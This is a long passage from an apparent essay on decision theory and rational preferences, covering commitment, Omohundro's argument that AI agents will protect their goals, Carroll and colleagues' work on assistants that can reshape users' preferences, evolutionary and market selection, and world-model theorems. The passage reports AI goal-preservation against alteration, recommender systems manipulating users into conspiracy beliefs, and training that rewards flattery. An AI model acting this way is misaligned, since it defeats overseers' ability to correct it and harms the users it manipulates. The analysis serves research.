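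Strotz also saw that commitment means letting one self overrule another. He compared a person over time to a family of brothers with an estate. Each year the eldest divides up the income, then dies, and the next brother takes over with his own favourites. The current head can set up a trust that his successors can't change, or he can give his favourites extra money while he still has control. Strotz found it hard to say what an impartial observer should want for the family.

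In practice, he suggested trusting people's judgement about periods that are all some way in the future. He would let a Mr Smith of the 1950s decide how to divide money between 1960 and 1970, but would worry about decisions that bring immediate pleasure but a later disadvantage. By this standard, the woman should follow the preferences she has on day 0, when both vouchers are in the future.

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes a compromise that treats a person's past, present and future selves as a group and takes a weighted average of their utilities, much as Harsanyi did for the members of a society. If the woman's valuations on day 0 and day 10 get equal weight, the $100 voucher averages (50 + 100)/2 = 75 and the $150 voucher averages (75 + 75)/2 = 75, so they tie. If every day from day 0 to day 10 gets equal weight, the $100 voucher averages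 only about 54.5, because ten of its eleven valuations are 50, and the $150 voucher ranks higher.

Averaging her valuations at different times with fixed weights gives her a fixed standard, which protects her from the dealer. But something has to determine the weights and put the valuations on a common scale. The method is also harder to apply to Hammond's addict, whose choice determines whether one of the selves will exist.

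### Will agents fix their own preferences?

An agent that can change its own preferences might prevent these conflicts from arising. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that self-improving systems will represent their goals as utility functions, and that almost all of them will then protect those functions from change. He imagined an arsonist altering a book-loving agent so that it enjoys burning books. The agent would then destroy books, which is a terrible outcome by its present preferences, so it has a reason to prevent the alteration.

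This argument applies only if the agent has present preferences about the distant future and its old and new preferences would lead to different choices. A program with preferences only about the result of its next move has no reason to avoid later changes in its preferences. Thornley acknowledged that an agent with a preferential gap, for example, may also have no reason to avoid acquiring a preference that fills the gap.

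An agent is also better able to protect its preferences if it has already settled what they are. *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2009), the text of a talk by Omohundro, describes a chess-playing system that is also supposed to play checkers and has to decide how to weigh the two games. A utility function can record that decision, but until the system has a utility function, it has no definite weights to protect.

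The argument also doesn't imply that an agent must protect itself if something else will pursue the same goal. Omohundro thought that an agent with many copies would find losing one less serious. But according to Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), such systems will usually still protect themselves, because they are more certain of their own commitment to the goal than of anyone else's.

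It isn't always obvious what protecting one's preferences would mean. The woman with the vouchers could keep her rule of halving the value of everything later, but on day 0 she doesn't want to follow that rule on day 10. She now gives all the days after day 0 the same weight, so if she could rewrite her future preferences, she would make herself keep valuing those days equally. To protect her present preferences about outcomes, she would have to abandon the rule that produced them. She would be consistent from then on, but if she had rewritten her preferences a day later, she would have favoured day 1 instead of day 0.

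Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, object that means-rationality (choosing suitable means to one's ends) does not require an agent to preserve its goals. An agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so the agent isn't failing to take a necessary means to any goal it has.

When Southan presented the paper on LessWrong, a commenter replied that AI systems will plausibly have preferences of the form

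E[Σₜ V₀(sₜ)]

where the values V₀ that the agent has now are used to judge its situation sₜ at every future time. In the discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan allowed that an agent might have a moral reason not to change. If it believes that some act is wrong, it may avoid becoming an agent that would do it. But he argued that defenders of goal preservation can't rely on this, because their thesis is supposed to hold without assuming that there are moral facts.

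They seem to need only the formula, not any moral facts. When the agent decides whether to change its goal, it still has the old one. An agent that maximises the total by V₀ won't change its goal if doing so would lower that total. Southan and his colleagues may be right that the agent breaks no rule of rationality once the goal has gone, but this does little to show that it would give up the goal in the first place.

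Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, found that for agents with randomly selected desires, instrumental rationality generally favours preserving those desires, but there are exceptions. Suppose a blackmailer threatens to do $1,000 of damage unless an agent pays him $100. If he can tell that the agent would rather suffer the damage than pay, he has no reason to threaten it. The agent may therefore gain by acquiring this preference and proving that it has done so, even though it would pay under its original preferences.

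Other agents want some of their own preferences to change. The man who refused the pill in an earlier section wanted to become attached to his future children. A woman might take a course in opera because she hopes to come to love it, but she would presumably object if someone drugged her into loving opera, and still more if someone drugged her into hating her friends. Omohundro's argument then suggests that she will protect her present preferences about which changes to allow, and satisfying those preferences may require her musical tastes to change.

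### Which preferences should an assistant satisfy?

These problems become harder when somebody else can influence how preferences change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to forget this and order fast food. The assistant could obey either request. It could also soothe her health worries until she is happy eating fast food every day.

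Carroll and colleagues start from a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning. At each step the system is in some state s and takes an action a, and the probability of the next state s′ depends only on s and a. The reward for the step is R(s, a, s′). They add the person's cognitive state θ, which includes any preferences, beliefs and emotions that affect how the person evaluates what happens. The system's actions can change θ, so the model has transition probabilities

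T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

and a separate reward function R_θ for each cognitive state. They call a problem normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to all the reward functions that the person could come to have.

In their main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob. Bob hates the idea at first, so the first exposure scores −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later exposure scores +100. If the system adds up his reactions as they occur, the total is zero after two exposures and +100 after three. It will therefore turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist if it plans for more than two steps. The original Bob would want the system never to show him this material, even if he became a conspiracy theorist, while the converted Bob would want it always to do so.

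Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives for such a system and found a problem with each:

| Objective | How it judges the system's actions | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By the person's preferences at each step | It rewards making people easier to satisfy, as with Bob |
| Final reward | By the person's preferences at the end | Manipulation can be best even over a single step, because earlier objections don't count |
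| Initial reward | By the person's preferences at the start | It can lock in those preferences, or make the person's later self miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | By the preferences the person would have had without the system | It gives no credit for helping people develop further, and can still reward harmful influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | By the person's preferences at each step, but those preferences must develop as they would have without the system | Often the system can do nothing useful |
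| Myopic reward | By the person's current preferences, one step at a time | It can still reward influence such as clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | By one set of preferences that the designer considers correct | Someone has to choose the set, and satisfying it may still move the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | By every set of preferences the person could come to have, none of which may be worse served than if the system did nothing | Doing nothing may be the only acceptable policy |

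A system can have a reason to change someone's preferences even if it judges everything by the ones he started with. Carroll and colleagues adapt another example from Parfit, about a man called Derek whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An assistant that serves his initial preferences will encourage him to write. Once he is a poet he will hate it, but the assistant will keep encouraging him because it considers only his initial preferences.

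They also prove a general result about real-time reward, for finite problems with two reward functions and an irreversible change from one to the other. Suppose the system can get a higher average reward per step, by some margin, after changing the person's preferences than the best it can get without changing them. Then a system that plans far enough ahead will always change them, because the reward it loses by making the change is fixed while the gain grows with every step.

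A shorter planning horizon therefore prevents some kinds of influence, by making them impossible or not worth the initial loss of reward, but it can encourage others. A recommender system that optimizes only for the next click may show people clickbait, while one that plans further ahead would take into account that they will stop trusting it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

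Carroll and colleagues argue that some existing systems approximately optimise some of these objectives. Recommender systems that learn from clicks are close to maximising real-time reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a language model's answers after reading them, so training is closer to maximising final reward. If flattering people makes them judge an answer more favourably, training may reward flattery. These comparisons depend on simplifying assumptions about how the systems are trained.

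Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, is a unanimous committee of all the people Bob could become. Among the policies that no member considers worse than inaction, it picks one that cannot be improved for any member without making things worse for another. Like the committees in earlier sections, it easily gets stuck on inaction. It is even more cautious than a committee of Bob's actual past and future selves, because people he may never become, such as a conspiracy theorist, also have a veto.

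Carroll and colleagues assume that the system knows exactly how a person's preferences will change, and that "doing nothing" is a clearly defined option for it. Their examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would fail with real people. Better information about people's preferences wouldn't remove the ambiguity, though, because Bob's two selves would still disagree.

The mathematics doesn't determine which of them is right either. The numbers could be the same if the system encouraged Bob to take up running, which he hated at first and then loved, but most people would call that good coaching. Carroll and colleagues note that some stories make the same influence look desirable. They suggest letting reward functions evaluate changes from one set of preferences to another, which their model doesn't do directly. Bob could then say that he hates running but would like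 to become someone who enjoys it, and that he doesn't want to become a conspiracy theorist, even if he would enjoy being one.

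## What evolution, markets and task performance select for

Suppose a company tries out many recommender systems and keeps whichever gets the most clicks. If Bob clicks more once he believes in conspiracy theories, the company will end up with a system that leads him to believe them. A selection process has a measure of success, such as clicks, offspring, money or test scores, and an agent's preferences affect its survival only by affecting that measure.

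### From undominated to selected

In *Selection Theorems*, Wentworth argues that if one strategy dominates another, selection should favour the dominating one, all else equal. However, a dominated strategy does worse by the agent's own standards, which may have little to do with survival. Suppose a trader wants only to give all her money to charity. Her preferences can satisfy all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and no dealer will money-pump her, but she will soon leave the market because she has no money left to trade.

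*Understanding Selection Theorems* closes this gap by assuming that the environment selects agents for how much they have of some measurable resource, and that every action is a bet that may use up some of the resource and may return some. Under its version of a coherence theorem, the best decision-maker maximises expected utility "with respect to the resource". This rules out the donkey-lover but leaves open how utility depends on the resource. An agent that maximises the expected amount can go bankrupt too, as the evolution and gambling examples will show.

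Selection also acts only against losses that actually happen. Suppose an animal loses 60 calories whenever it meets a certain series of options, and avoiding the loss would take extra brain tissue that uses one calorie a day. The tissue saves more calories than it uses only if the series comes up more often than once every 60 days. Even then, some animal has to be born with the tissue before selection can favour it.

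Starlings can make choices that lose them food in a situation their ancestors probably never faced. In *Irrational choice and the value of information*, Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2015) let starlings choose between options that delivered food with different probabilities after a delay. With some options, the birds learned straight away whether food was coming, although they could do nothing with the information. They strongly preferred an informative option even when it delivered food less often, but not when the information came only just before the outcome.

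In the wild, information like this is often useful. A predator that knows its prey is escaping can abandon the chase and look for something else. Vasconcelos and colleagues calculated that the starlings' preferences would maximise their gains if they could use the information in this way. The food that starlings lose in the laboratory is therefore weak evidence that selection will remove the preference.

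Computation also uses resources, and a utility function sometimes uses fewer than the alternative. Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, compares two ways of building an animal that chooses correctly between any two of N foods. One is to store the right choice for every pair, which takes N(N − 1)/2 entries. The other is to store one number for each food and compare the numbers. For 100 foods, that is 4,950 entries or 100 numbers, so the utility function uses fewer resources unless the machinery for comparing numbers requires a lot of them.

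An agent with complete preferences can rank 100 foods by storing one number for each, while a committee with two members would need 200 numbers. This favours complete preferences, at least over familiar options. But an animal that rarely meets a food may do better not to store a number for it at all.

The numbers also have limited precision. In another of Robson's models, an animal picks between two foods drawn at random from the same distribution, but it can tell only whether each is better or worse than some threshold. If both are on the same side, it guesses. The best threshold is the median food, and the animal then picks the worse food a quarter of the time. With N thresholds in the best positions, it makes a mistake with probability 1/(2(N + 1)), so nine thresholds reduce its error rate to 5%.

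The best thresholds depend on which foods are around. If the animal moves somewhere richer, the thresholds should rise, so it will start to distinguish some foods it used to treat alike and stop distinguishing others. Its preferences between foods therefore change and depend on its history, even though it always tries to get the best food. Robson points out that this matters less as precision becomes easier to achieve.

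### Gambles that a whole lineage shares

Suppose each individual in an asexual population has 1.8 offspring on average in a good year and 0.5 in a bad year, then dies. Good and bad years are equally likely, so the average is (1.8 + 0.5)/2 = 1.15. Whether the population grows depends on whether all individuals have their good years at the same time.

If each individual has its own good and bad years, about half of them do well in every generation, and a large population grows by a factor of 1.15. If they all share the same luck, a typical pair of generations multiplies the population by 1.8 × 0.5 = 0.9, or by √0.9 ≈ 0.95 per generation. After 20 generations with equally many good and bad years, 1,000 individuals become about 16,400 in the first case and 349 in the second.

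The average size of the second population across all its possible histories is also about 16,400, but this average depends heavily on very lucky histories. In the luckiest one, which has a chance of less than one in a million, 20 good years in a row bring the population to 127 million.

Robson (1996), in *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility*, worked out which attitude to risk selection favours in such cases. If the environment is fixed and all risk is individual, the type with the most expected offspring wins. This gives individuals an ordinary utility function over goods, in which the utility of a bundle is the number of offspring it can be expected to produce. If the environment varies, the winning type is the one that maximises

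Σₛ πₛ·ln(mₛ)

where πₛ is the probability of environment s and mₛ is the type's average number of offspring in that environment. Individual risk is averaged inside the logarithm, where it does no harm. Shared risk stays outside and lowers the growth rate.

This criterion can favour a gamble that an individual would consider strictly worse. Suppose all members of one type share a single gamble between 1.8 and 0.5 offspring, while each member of another type takes a separate gamble between 1.7 and 0.5. Anyone who cares only about her own number of offspring should prefer the shared gamble, because it has the same odds and a higher best outcome. But the type that takes separate gambles grows by a factor of 1.1 per generation, while the other shrinks. An undominated choice therefore need not be selected, even when the individual's goal and the measure of success are both offspring.

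Adding the environment to the description of each outcome does not fully restore expected utility. Robson's 2001 survey describes an example from Cooper and Kaplan in which animals grow either white or dark fur before a winter that may be snowy or clear. In the extreme version, white animals survive only snowy winters and dark animals only clear ones, so a lineage that always grows the same colour dies out in the first winter that doesn't suit it. A lineage in which each animal effectively tosses a coin loses half its members every winter but never all of them. An expected-utility maximiser can never strictly prefer a coin toss between two options to each of them.

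Bergstrom's squirrels, in the same survey, are a less extreme case. A squirrel that gathers enough nuts for a long winter has a 1/2 chance of surviving the autumn, and one that gathers only enough for a short winter has a 3/4 chance. If long winters have probability α, the fittest type gathers for a long winter with probability 3α. If one winter in a hundred is long, 3% of the squirrels gather for a long winter. Each of them has a 50% chance of surviving the year, but would have a 74% chance if it gathered only enough for a short winter.

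An individual squirrel's choices are hard to explain with a utility function for its own survival, but its lineage acts as if it maximised the expected logarithm of its size. So selection can produce something like an expected-utility maximiser at the level of the lineage but not of the individual.

The contrast between individual and shared risk partly depends on the safe alternative, which in the example was to have exactly 1.15 offspring. *Evolved Attitudes to Idiosyncratic and Aggregate Risk in Age-Structured Populations* (Robson and Samuelson, 2019) discusses a result by Robatto and Szentes, who describe the same kind of population by its continuous rate of growth. The factors 1.8 and 0.5 correspond to rates of 0.588 and −0.693, which average about −0.053. A population that always grew at this average rate would do exactly as well as one that shared the gamble. This is consistent with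 the example, because a constant rate of −0.053 means about 0.95 offspring per generation, not 1.15.

Robson and Samuelson find that the contrast returns in continuous time when fertility depends on age. For example, if nobody can reproduce before a certain age, and fertility after that age rises and falls for everyone together, the population grows more slowly than it would if fertility stayed at its average. When shared changes in income are rare, selection in their model favours seeking risk when young and avoiding it when old.

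### A forager with cyclic choices

*Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (McNamara, Trimmer and Houston, 2014) showed that an animal which maximises its rate of food gain may also make cyclic choices, which violate transitivity. This can happen because the food in front of it can be a clue to what will be available soon, and an option it ignores now may disappear or return.

In a simplified example, a bird can eat a seed, which provides 5 units of food and takes one minute, a nut, which provides 7 and takes two, or a snail, which provides 9 and takes three. Nuts are available only when food is plentiful. The bird can then expect to find 3 units a minute for the rest of the day, compared with only 1 when there are no nuts. The value of each item is the food it provides minus the food the bird could have found while eating it.

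| On offer | Expected food per minute later | Value of each choice | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed or nut | 3 | seed 5 − 3 = 2, nut 7 − 6 = 1 | seed |
| Nut or snail | 3 | nut 7 − 6 = 1, snail 9 − 9 = 0 | nut |
| Seed or snail | 1 | seed 5 − 1 = 4, snail 9 − 3 = 6 | snail |

The bird chooses the seed over the nut, the nut over the snail, and the snail over the seed, and every choice maximises the food it gets that day.

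The violation disappears when the options are redescribed as "a seed when food is plentiful" and "a seed when food is scarce". These lead to different amounts of food by the evening, and the bird always picks the option that yields more. *The non-Independence of superficially-Irrelevant Alternatives*, a LessWrong post about the paper, likewise argues that preferring one food while expecting more of the other does not imply preferring it in all circumstances. This redescription has a clear justification, unlike the one used for the candidate in the dean's office, because the difference affects how much the bird eats.

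The bird is still exploitable. An experimenter who puts nuts where food is scarce can make it choose a seed worth 4 over a nut worth 5. It will lose one unit each time until it learns that nuts are no longer a sign of plenty.

An unchosen option can affect choices even if it carries no information. Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007), in *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization*, found cyclic choices in animals for which an unchosen option acts as insurance against a run of bad luck. An animal's condition can have a similar effect, since food is worth more to a hungry animal. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* treats an option's value as depending on both its properties and the chooser's state. In Wentworth's terms, hunger is a hidden state, and including it in the description can remove the cycle.

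Some violations may instead be side effects of decision mechanisms that use few resources. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* reports that about twice as many worms went to one odour as to another when the third choice was a neutral liquid. When a third odour replaced the liquid, about twice as many went to the second odour as to the first, although only about 10% of the worms went to the new one. The study traces the irrational behaviour to interactions inside single sensory neurons. It is hard to think of any information the third odour could give a worm that would justify the reversal, though there may be some.

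*Factors Modulating the Occurrence of the Selective-Value Effect in Tufted Capuchin Monkeys* concludes that "natural selection does not operate under principles of coherence". This is true of the process, but the organisms it produces often have fairly coherent preferences. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* reports that analyses of many data sets from people and animals have found relatively few violations of transitivity.

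### Rewards that might disappear

The woman with the vouchers in the previous section preferred $100 today to $150 tomorrow, but preferred $150 on day 11 to $100 on day 10. Evolution may select for this pattern because a delayed reward may disappear. If it has a 60% chance of still being there, it is worth 60% as much.

If rewards disappear at a known constant rate λ, the chance that one lasts t days is e^(−λt), and an agent should discount exponentially. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, considered an agent that does not know the rate. It has to average e^(−λt) over all the rates it considers possible. If its uncertainty about λ has an exponential distribution with an average of k per day, the result is

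1/(1 + kt)

With k = 1, the agent values $100 today at 100 and $150 tomorrow at 75. It values $100 on day 10 at 100/11 ≈ 9.1 and $150 on day 11 at 150/12 = 12.5. Like the woman, it therefore prefers $100 today to $150 tomorrow, but prefers $150 on day 11 to $100 on day 10. It has these preferences because long delays matter mostly in a world where rewards rarely disappear.

However, Dasgupta and Maskin point out in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting* that this does not explain why anyone would change her mind. Suppose the agent plans to wait for the $150, and both rewards are still there on day 10. It has now learned that rewards probably last a long time. The chance that the larger reward lasts another day is (1/12)/(1/11) = 11/12, so it is worth $137.50, and the agent has even more reason to wait. Sozou's agent treats two separate problems differently, but it keeps to its plan within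 each.

An animal could still reverse its choices if it followed a fixed rule of discounting by 1/(1 + t) and ignored what it had learned while waiting. The rule would be harmless in an environment where every choice was new.

Dasgupta and Maskin offer another explanation, in which reversing a preference benefits the animal. A blackbird must watch either a raspberry bush or a blackberry bush, and crows may eat all the fruit before it ripens. Suppose the crows come with probability 1/2 each night. The raspberries are worth 100 and normally ripen on day 2, and the blackberries are worth 150 and normally ripen on day 3. Each also has a 20% chance of ripening on any earlier day, starting with day 1.

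On day 0, the raspberries are worth 100 × (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.25) = 30. The blackberries are worth 150 × (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.125) = 33.75, so the bird watches the blackberries. If nothing has ripened or disappeared by the end of day 1, the raspberries are worth 50 and the blackberries about 46.9, so the bird should switch to the raspberries. The ranking changes because the chance of an early harvest made up a larger share of the blackberries' initial value, and that chance has passed.

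A dealer who sold the bird one bush and then the other would not be exploiting it, because the bird's information has changed. The same urge could lead the bird to choose badly if the fruit always ripened on schedule. Dasgupta and Maskin think people who spend their Christmas savings in the summer may have a similar problem.

Robson argues in his survey that evolutionary models without mistakes usually produce time consistency, because a plan that leads to more descendants than another will still do so later unless something has changed. But Robson and Samuelson (2009), in *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty*, found that shared risks to survival can push agents away from exponential discounting. Evolution therefore does not guarantee a constant discount rate. If an animal's discount rate is observed to vary, that does not show the animal would give something up to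 undo its own choices.

### The Kelly rule

Success in a market is measured by wealth, which compounds as a population does. In 1956, John Kelly of Bell Labs published a rule for such cases, which is to choose the bets that maximise the expected logarithm of one's wealth. Wentworth lists this rule among existing selection theorems.

Suppose a gambler can bet at even odds, again and again, on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. If she bets a fraction f of her wealth on heads each time, the logarithm of her wealth grows on average by

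0.6·ln(1 + f) + 0.4·ln(1 − f)

per bet. This is highest when f is 0.2. The table compares some other fractions.

| Fraction bet | Change in expected wealth per bet | Long-run growth per bet |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | +1% | +0.9% |
| 20% | +4% | +2.0% |
| 50% | +10% | −3.3% |
| 100% | +20% | bankrupt after the first tails |

Someone who maximises her expected wealth bets everything each time. She may satisfy all the axioms of expected utility, but she will almost certainly go bankrupt. In the long run, a gambler who follows the Kelly rule almost certainly ends up richer than one who always bets some other fixed fraction.

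The rule is Robson's criterion for shared risk, with wealth in place of lineage size. The squirrels resemble a gambler who spreads her bets, except that each squirrel is part of the stake.

### Which traders survive

Kelly's gambler faces fixed odds, but in a market the odds depend on what other traders do. In *Evolution and Market Behavior* (1992), the economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley studied traders who all invest the same fixed fraction of their wealth in tickets that each pay out in one possible state of the world. The Kelly rule in this market is to divide the money among the tickets in proportion to the true probabilities, and they found that a trader who does this will survive whatever the prices are. A trader with correct beliefs may not survive if her utility function leads her to divide her money differently.

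Suppose a fair coin decides which tickets pay, and nearly all the wealth belongs to a trader who follows the Kelly rule but wrongly thinks heads has a probability of 52%. He spends 52% of his money on heads tickets, and this sets the prices. A second trader knows that the coin is fair, and her utility is her wealth to the power of 2/3, so she is bolder than the Kelly rule. Because tails tickets are cheap, she spends about 54% of her money on them and 46% on heads. Over a typical pair of tosses, her share of the market's wealth is multiplied by

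(0.46/0.52) × (0.54/0.48) ≈ 0.995

Her beliefs are right and his are wrong, but she bets more on hers than market selection favours, so she loses about a quarter of one per cent per toss.

Alvaro Sandroni's *Do Markets Favor Agents Able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (2000) reaches a different conclusion because it lets traders choose how much to save. Among equally patient traders, those with the most accurate beliefs survive, whatever their attitude to risk. Blume and Easley generalised this result in *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (2006). They assume that total resources stay within fixed bounds and that markets are complete, meaning that traders can buy or sell a claim on every possible future event.

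With complete markets, trade continues until nobody can gain without someone else losing. For any two traders A and B with discount factors β, this requires

u′_A(c_A)/u′_B(c_B) = K × (β_B/β_A)ᵗ × P_B/P_A

Here c is what each trader consumes on day t, u′ is the value of consuming slightly more, P is the probability each trader initially gave to everything that has happened so far, and K is a constant. If B's predictions are worse than A's, P_B/P_A shrinks towards zero. A's consumption has an upper limit, so the left-hand side can shrink to zero only if B's u′ grows without limit, which means B has almost nothing left to consume.

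For example, if A knows that a coin is fair and B thinks heads has a probability of 60%, the ratio falls by about 2% per toss. After 500 typical tosses it is about 1/27,000. B's attitude to risk affects only how his consumption shrinks. But he can survive by being more patient. If B's discount factor is 0.99 and A's is 0.96, the right-hand side grows by about 1% per toss, and A disappears instead.

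The argument needs complete markets because B loses his wealth by selling claims on events that he wrongly thinks unlikely. Suppose the only thing to buy is a share in a single farm. Then A cannot bet against B's beliefs about the harvest, and they can differ only in how much they save. If B is too optimistic about the farm, he may save more than A, and his share will grow. Blume and Easley showed that when markets are incomplete, traders with wrong beliefs can drive out traders with correct beliefs, and utility functions can matter again.

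These results offer little support for the axioms, because Sandroni, and Blume and Easley, assume that traders already maximise expected utility, and the market then selects among them for accuracy and patience. The results do bear on whether a market as a whole has hidden state. If complete markets eventually leave only equally patient traders with the same beliefs, those traders no longer have a reason to bet against each other, and the market acts like a single consumer with fixed weights. The path dependence that Wentworth described would then fade, though it can persist in incomplete markets or while traders still disagree.

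### Competence at many goals

A designer who selects systems for task performance may learn something about their internal workings without knowing their preferences. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent that is good enough at a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned how its environment works.

The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, and the agent can see which state it is in. The probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a leads from state s to state s′ never changes, and the agent can get from every state to every other. A world model is an estimate of these probabilities with a limited error. A goal is either a sequence of steps, such as "reach the kitchen, then press the button", or a set of alternative sequences, any one of which is enough to achieve the goal. The goal's depth is the length of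 its longest sequence.

The agent is a policy that takes a goal and the history so far, and chooses an action. For every goal of depth n or less, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If the best policy would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 72% of the time. Richens and colleagues prove that for any n above 1, one can use the policy to estimate every transition probability P with an error of at most

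√(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals and seeing which alternative it pursues. Suppose the lift comes 70% of the time when a robot presses the lift button. We can ask the robot to raise one arm and then press the button ten times. It succeeds if it raises its left arm and the lift comes at most k times, or if it raises its right arm and the lift comes more than k times. The arm it raises shows which alternative it has chosen.

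When k is 6, the left-arm goal has a 35% chance of success and the right-arm goal has a 65% chance. When k is 7, the left-arm goal has a 62% chance and the right-arm goal has a 38% chance. A good robot raises its right arm when k is 6 and its left arm when k is 7, and this switch shows that the lift comes about seven times in ten. Even an imperfect robot must make the same choices if δ is 0.3, because it has to achieve at least 70% of the best possible chance and the worse alternative falls short of that in both cases.

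The argument assumes that the robot has two actions, so that it can show its choice, and that it can get back to the button after each attempt. Longer goals allow more attempts, which makes the estimate more accurate. With P = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 when n = 101 and about 0.007 when n = 10,001.

The error bound is less informative for rare events. If the lift catches fire one time in 1,000, the bound with n = 101 is almost five times that probability, so the robot's estimate of the fire risk may be far off. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent which is optimal only for goals it must achieve with its next action need not have a world model. For example, such an agent might reliably press the better of two buttons, but its choices would be the same whether the buttons work 90% and 80% of the time or 20% and 10%.

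They tested a simplified procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's assumption did not hold. But when the agents did well on average at long goals, the procedure recovered the transition probabilities with a small average error, which fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

The theorem does not require the agent to have complete preferences over goals, or any at all. Somebody else supplies each goal, and the agent need not rank fetching coffee against calling the lift. For a single goal, the agent comes close to maximising expected utility, where success is worth 1 and failure 0, but nothing combines these utilities into one function covering all goals. The goals also depend on the past, so the robot has to remember how many times the lift has come.

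This result differs from Savage's theorem, which constructs beliefs from preferences that satisfy his axioms. As Richens and colleagues point out, it may be possible to assign beliefs and utilities to an agent that acts at random and has learned nothing. Their theorem is about the actual environment, so an agent cannot satisfy its assumptions by luck, as it can with Savage's axioms.

They also distinguish it from the good regulator theorem of 1970, another result on Wentworth's list. According to Richens and colleagues, that theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, the controller's action is a fixed function of the state, though it is supposed to show that anything that controls a system must contain a model of it. The function could prescribe the same action in every state, and it would then be a poor model of the system.

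Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt had proved a related result in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024). Their agent has one task but must do it well under many changes to its environment, and it is told what each change is. They assume that the agent's decision does not affect the relevant parts of the environment, and that the changes can alter which decision is best. An agent that does well enough under all these changes must have learned an approximate causal model, which describes what would happen if someone intervened.

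The proof again relies on finding the point at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose a farmer should cover her crops if the chance of hail is above 50%. We tell her that someone will cause hail with probability q and otherwise leave the weather alone. If she starts covering her crops when q reaches 0.375, then the natural chance of hail, h, satisfies 0.375 + 0.625h = 0.5, so h is 0.2. Repeating this with changes to the clouds or the temperature shows whether each affects hail.

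An agent needs to know more to cope with new environments than to achieve new goals in a familiar one. If a thermometer and a heater always change together, a robot can plan well by knowing how they change, without knowing which causes the other. It needs to know which is the cause if someone might heat the thermometer with a match.

The 2025 theorem proves that the information can be recovered from the policy's responses, but Richens and colleagues say that it does not show how the agent uses the information, for example whether it plans. The agent might have no separate part that resembles a map. The theorem also assumes competence at many goals, so it applies to an evolved or trained system only if selection produced that competence. An insect that survives by doing one thing well may not need such broad competence.

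The original proof also assumes that the agent sees the whole state of its environment and never acts at random. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), argues that the conclusion still holds in more general settings. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a paper about language models that simulate environments for other AI systems, takes the 2025 theorem to show that world models are "necessary for general-purpose agents". It gives this as a reason to train models to predict what an environment will do next, either as separate simulators or as part of the agent.

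Adding a world model may be a good way to build agents, but the theorem supports this only indirectly. If every sufficiently capable agent contains a world model, a designer can get one by training for capability alone. The theorem also does not imply that adding a world model to a weak agent will make it capable, since the agent may still plan badly.

### Products of optimisation in general

The theorems of Richens and his colleagues still apply only to systems that choose actions. In a review of *Selection Theorems*, DragonGod proposed studying everything that optimisation produces, under the name "artifacts". Examples include the human brain, trained machine-learning models, the quicksort algorithm, and the number 1.41421356237, which Newton's method gives for the square root of 2.

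DragonGod distinguishes two kinds of theorem about artifacts. A constructor theorem would let us predict what kind of artifact an optimisation process will produce, given its objective and the space of possible designs. An artifact theorem would let us infer from an artifact which objectives could have produced it. DragonGod expects two processes with the same objective, design space and power to be equivalent for this purpose, so their other details would not matter.

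DragonGod hopes for guarantees about the safety of AI systems that hold however people build them, modeled on a result about sorting. Ten items have 3,628,800 possible orders, and 21 yes-or-no comparisons can distinguish at most 2,097,152 of them. So every algorithm that sorts ten items by comparing pairs will sometimes need at least 22 comparisons, whatever computer it runs on.

The sorting result is strong because it assumes that the algorithm works by comparing pairs. The limit does not apply to an algorithm that sorts whole numbers by their digits. The results about agents also depend on restrictive assumptions. Robson's result requires specifying who shares a risk, Blume and Easley's requires complete markets, and Richens and colleagues' requires competence at goals with several steps. A theorem that covered both the human brain and the number 1.41421356237 could use none of these assumptions,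 and it is difficult to see what it could establish about either.

The objective may also not determine the artifact's structure. If a designer selects systems only for how well their next action achieves goals, a system with a world model and a system without one can both score perfectly. Which one she gets will depend on the details that DragonGod wants to ignore, such as which is easier for the training process to find.

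DragonGod wanted the broader category to include language models trained only to predict text. The 2025 theorem can apply to these models, because it assumes nothing about how a system was trained or whether it has preferences of its own. But it requires a policy that turns goals into actions, and a text predictor becomes such a policy only when somebody gives it a goal and carries out what it writes.

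## Preferences found in and trained into AI systems

Researchers can also describe two possible futures to a language model and ask which it prefers. If its answers fit a utility function, training may have produced something like the agent that coherence arguments describe, even though no theorem implies that training must do so.

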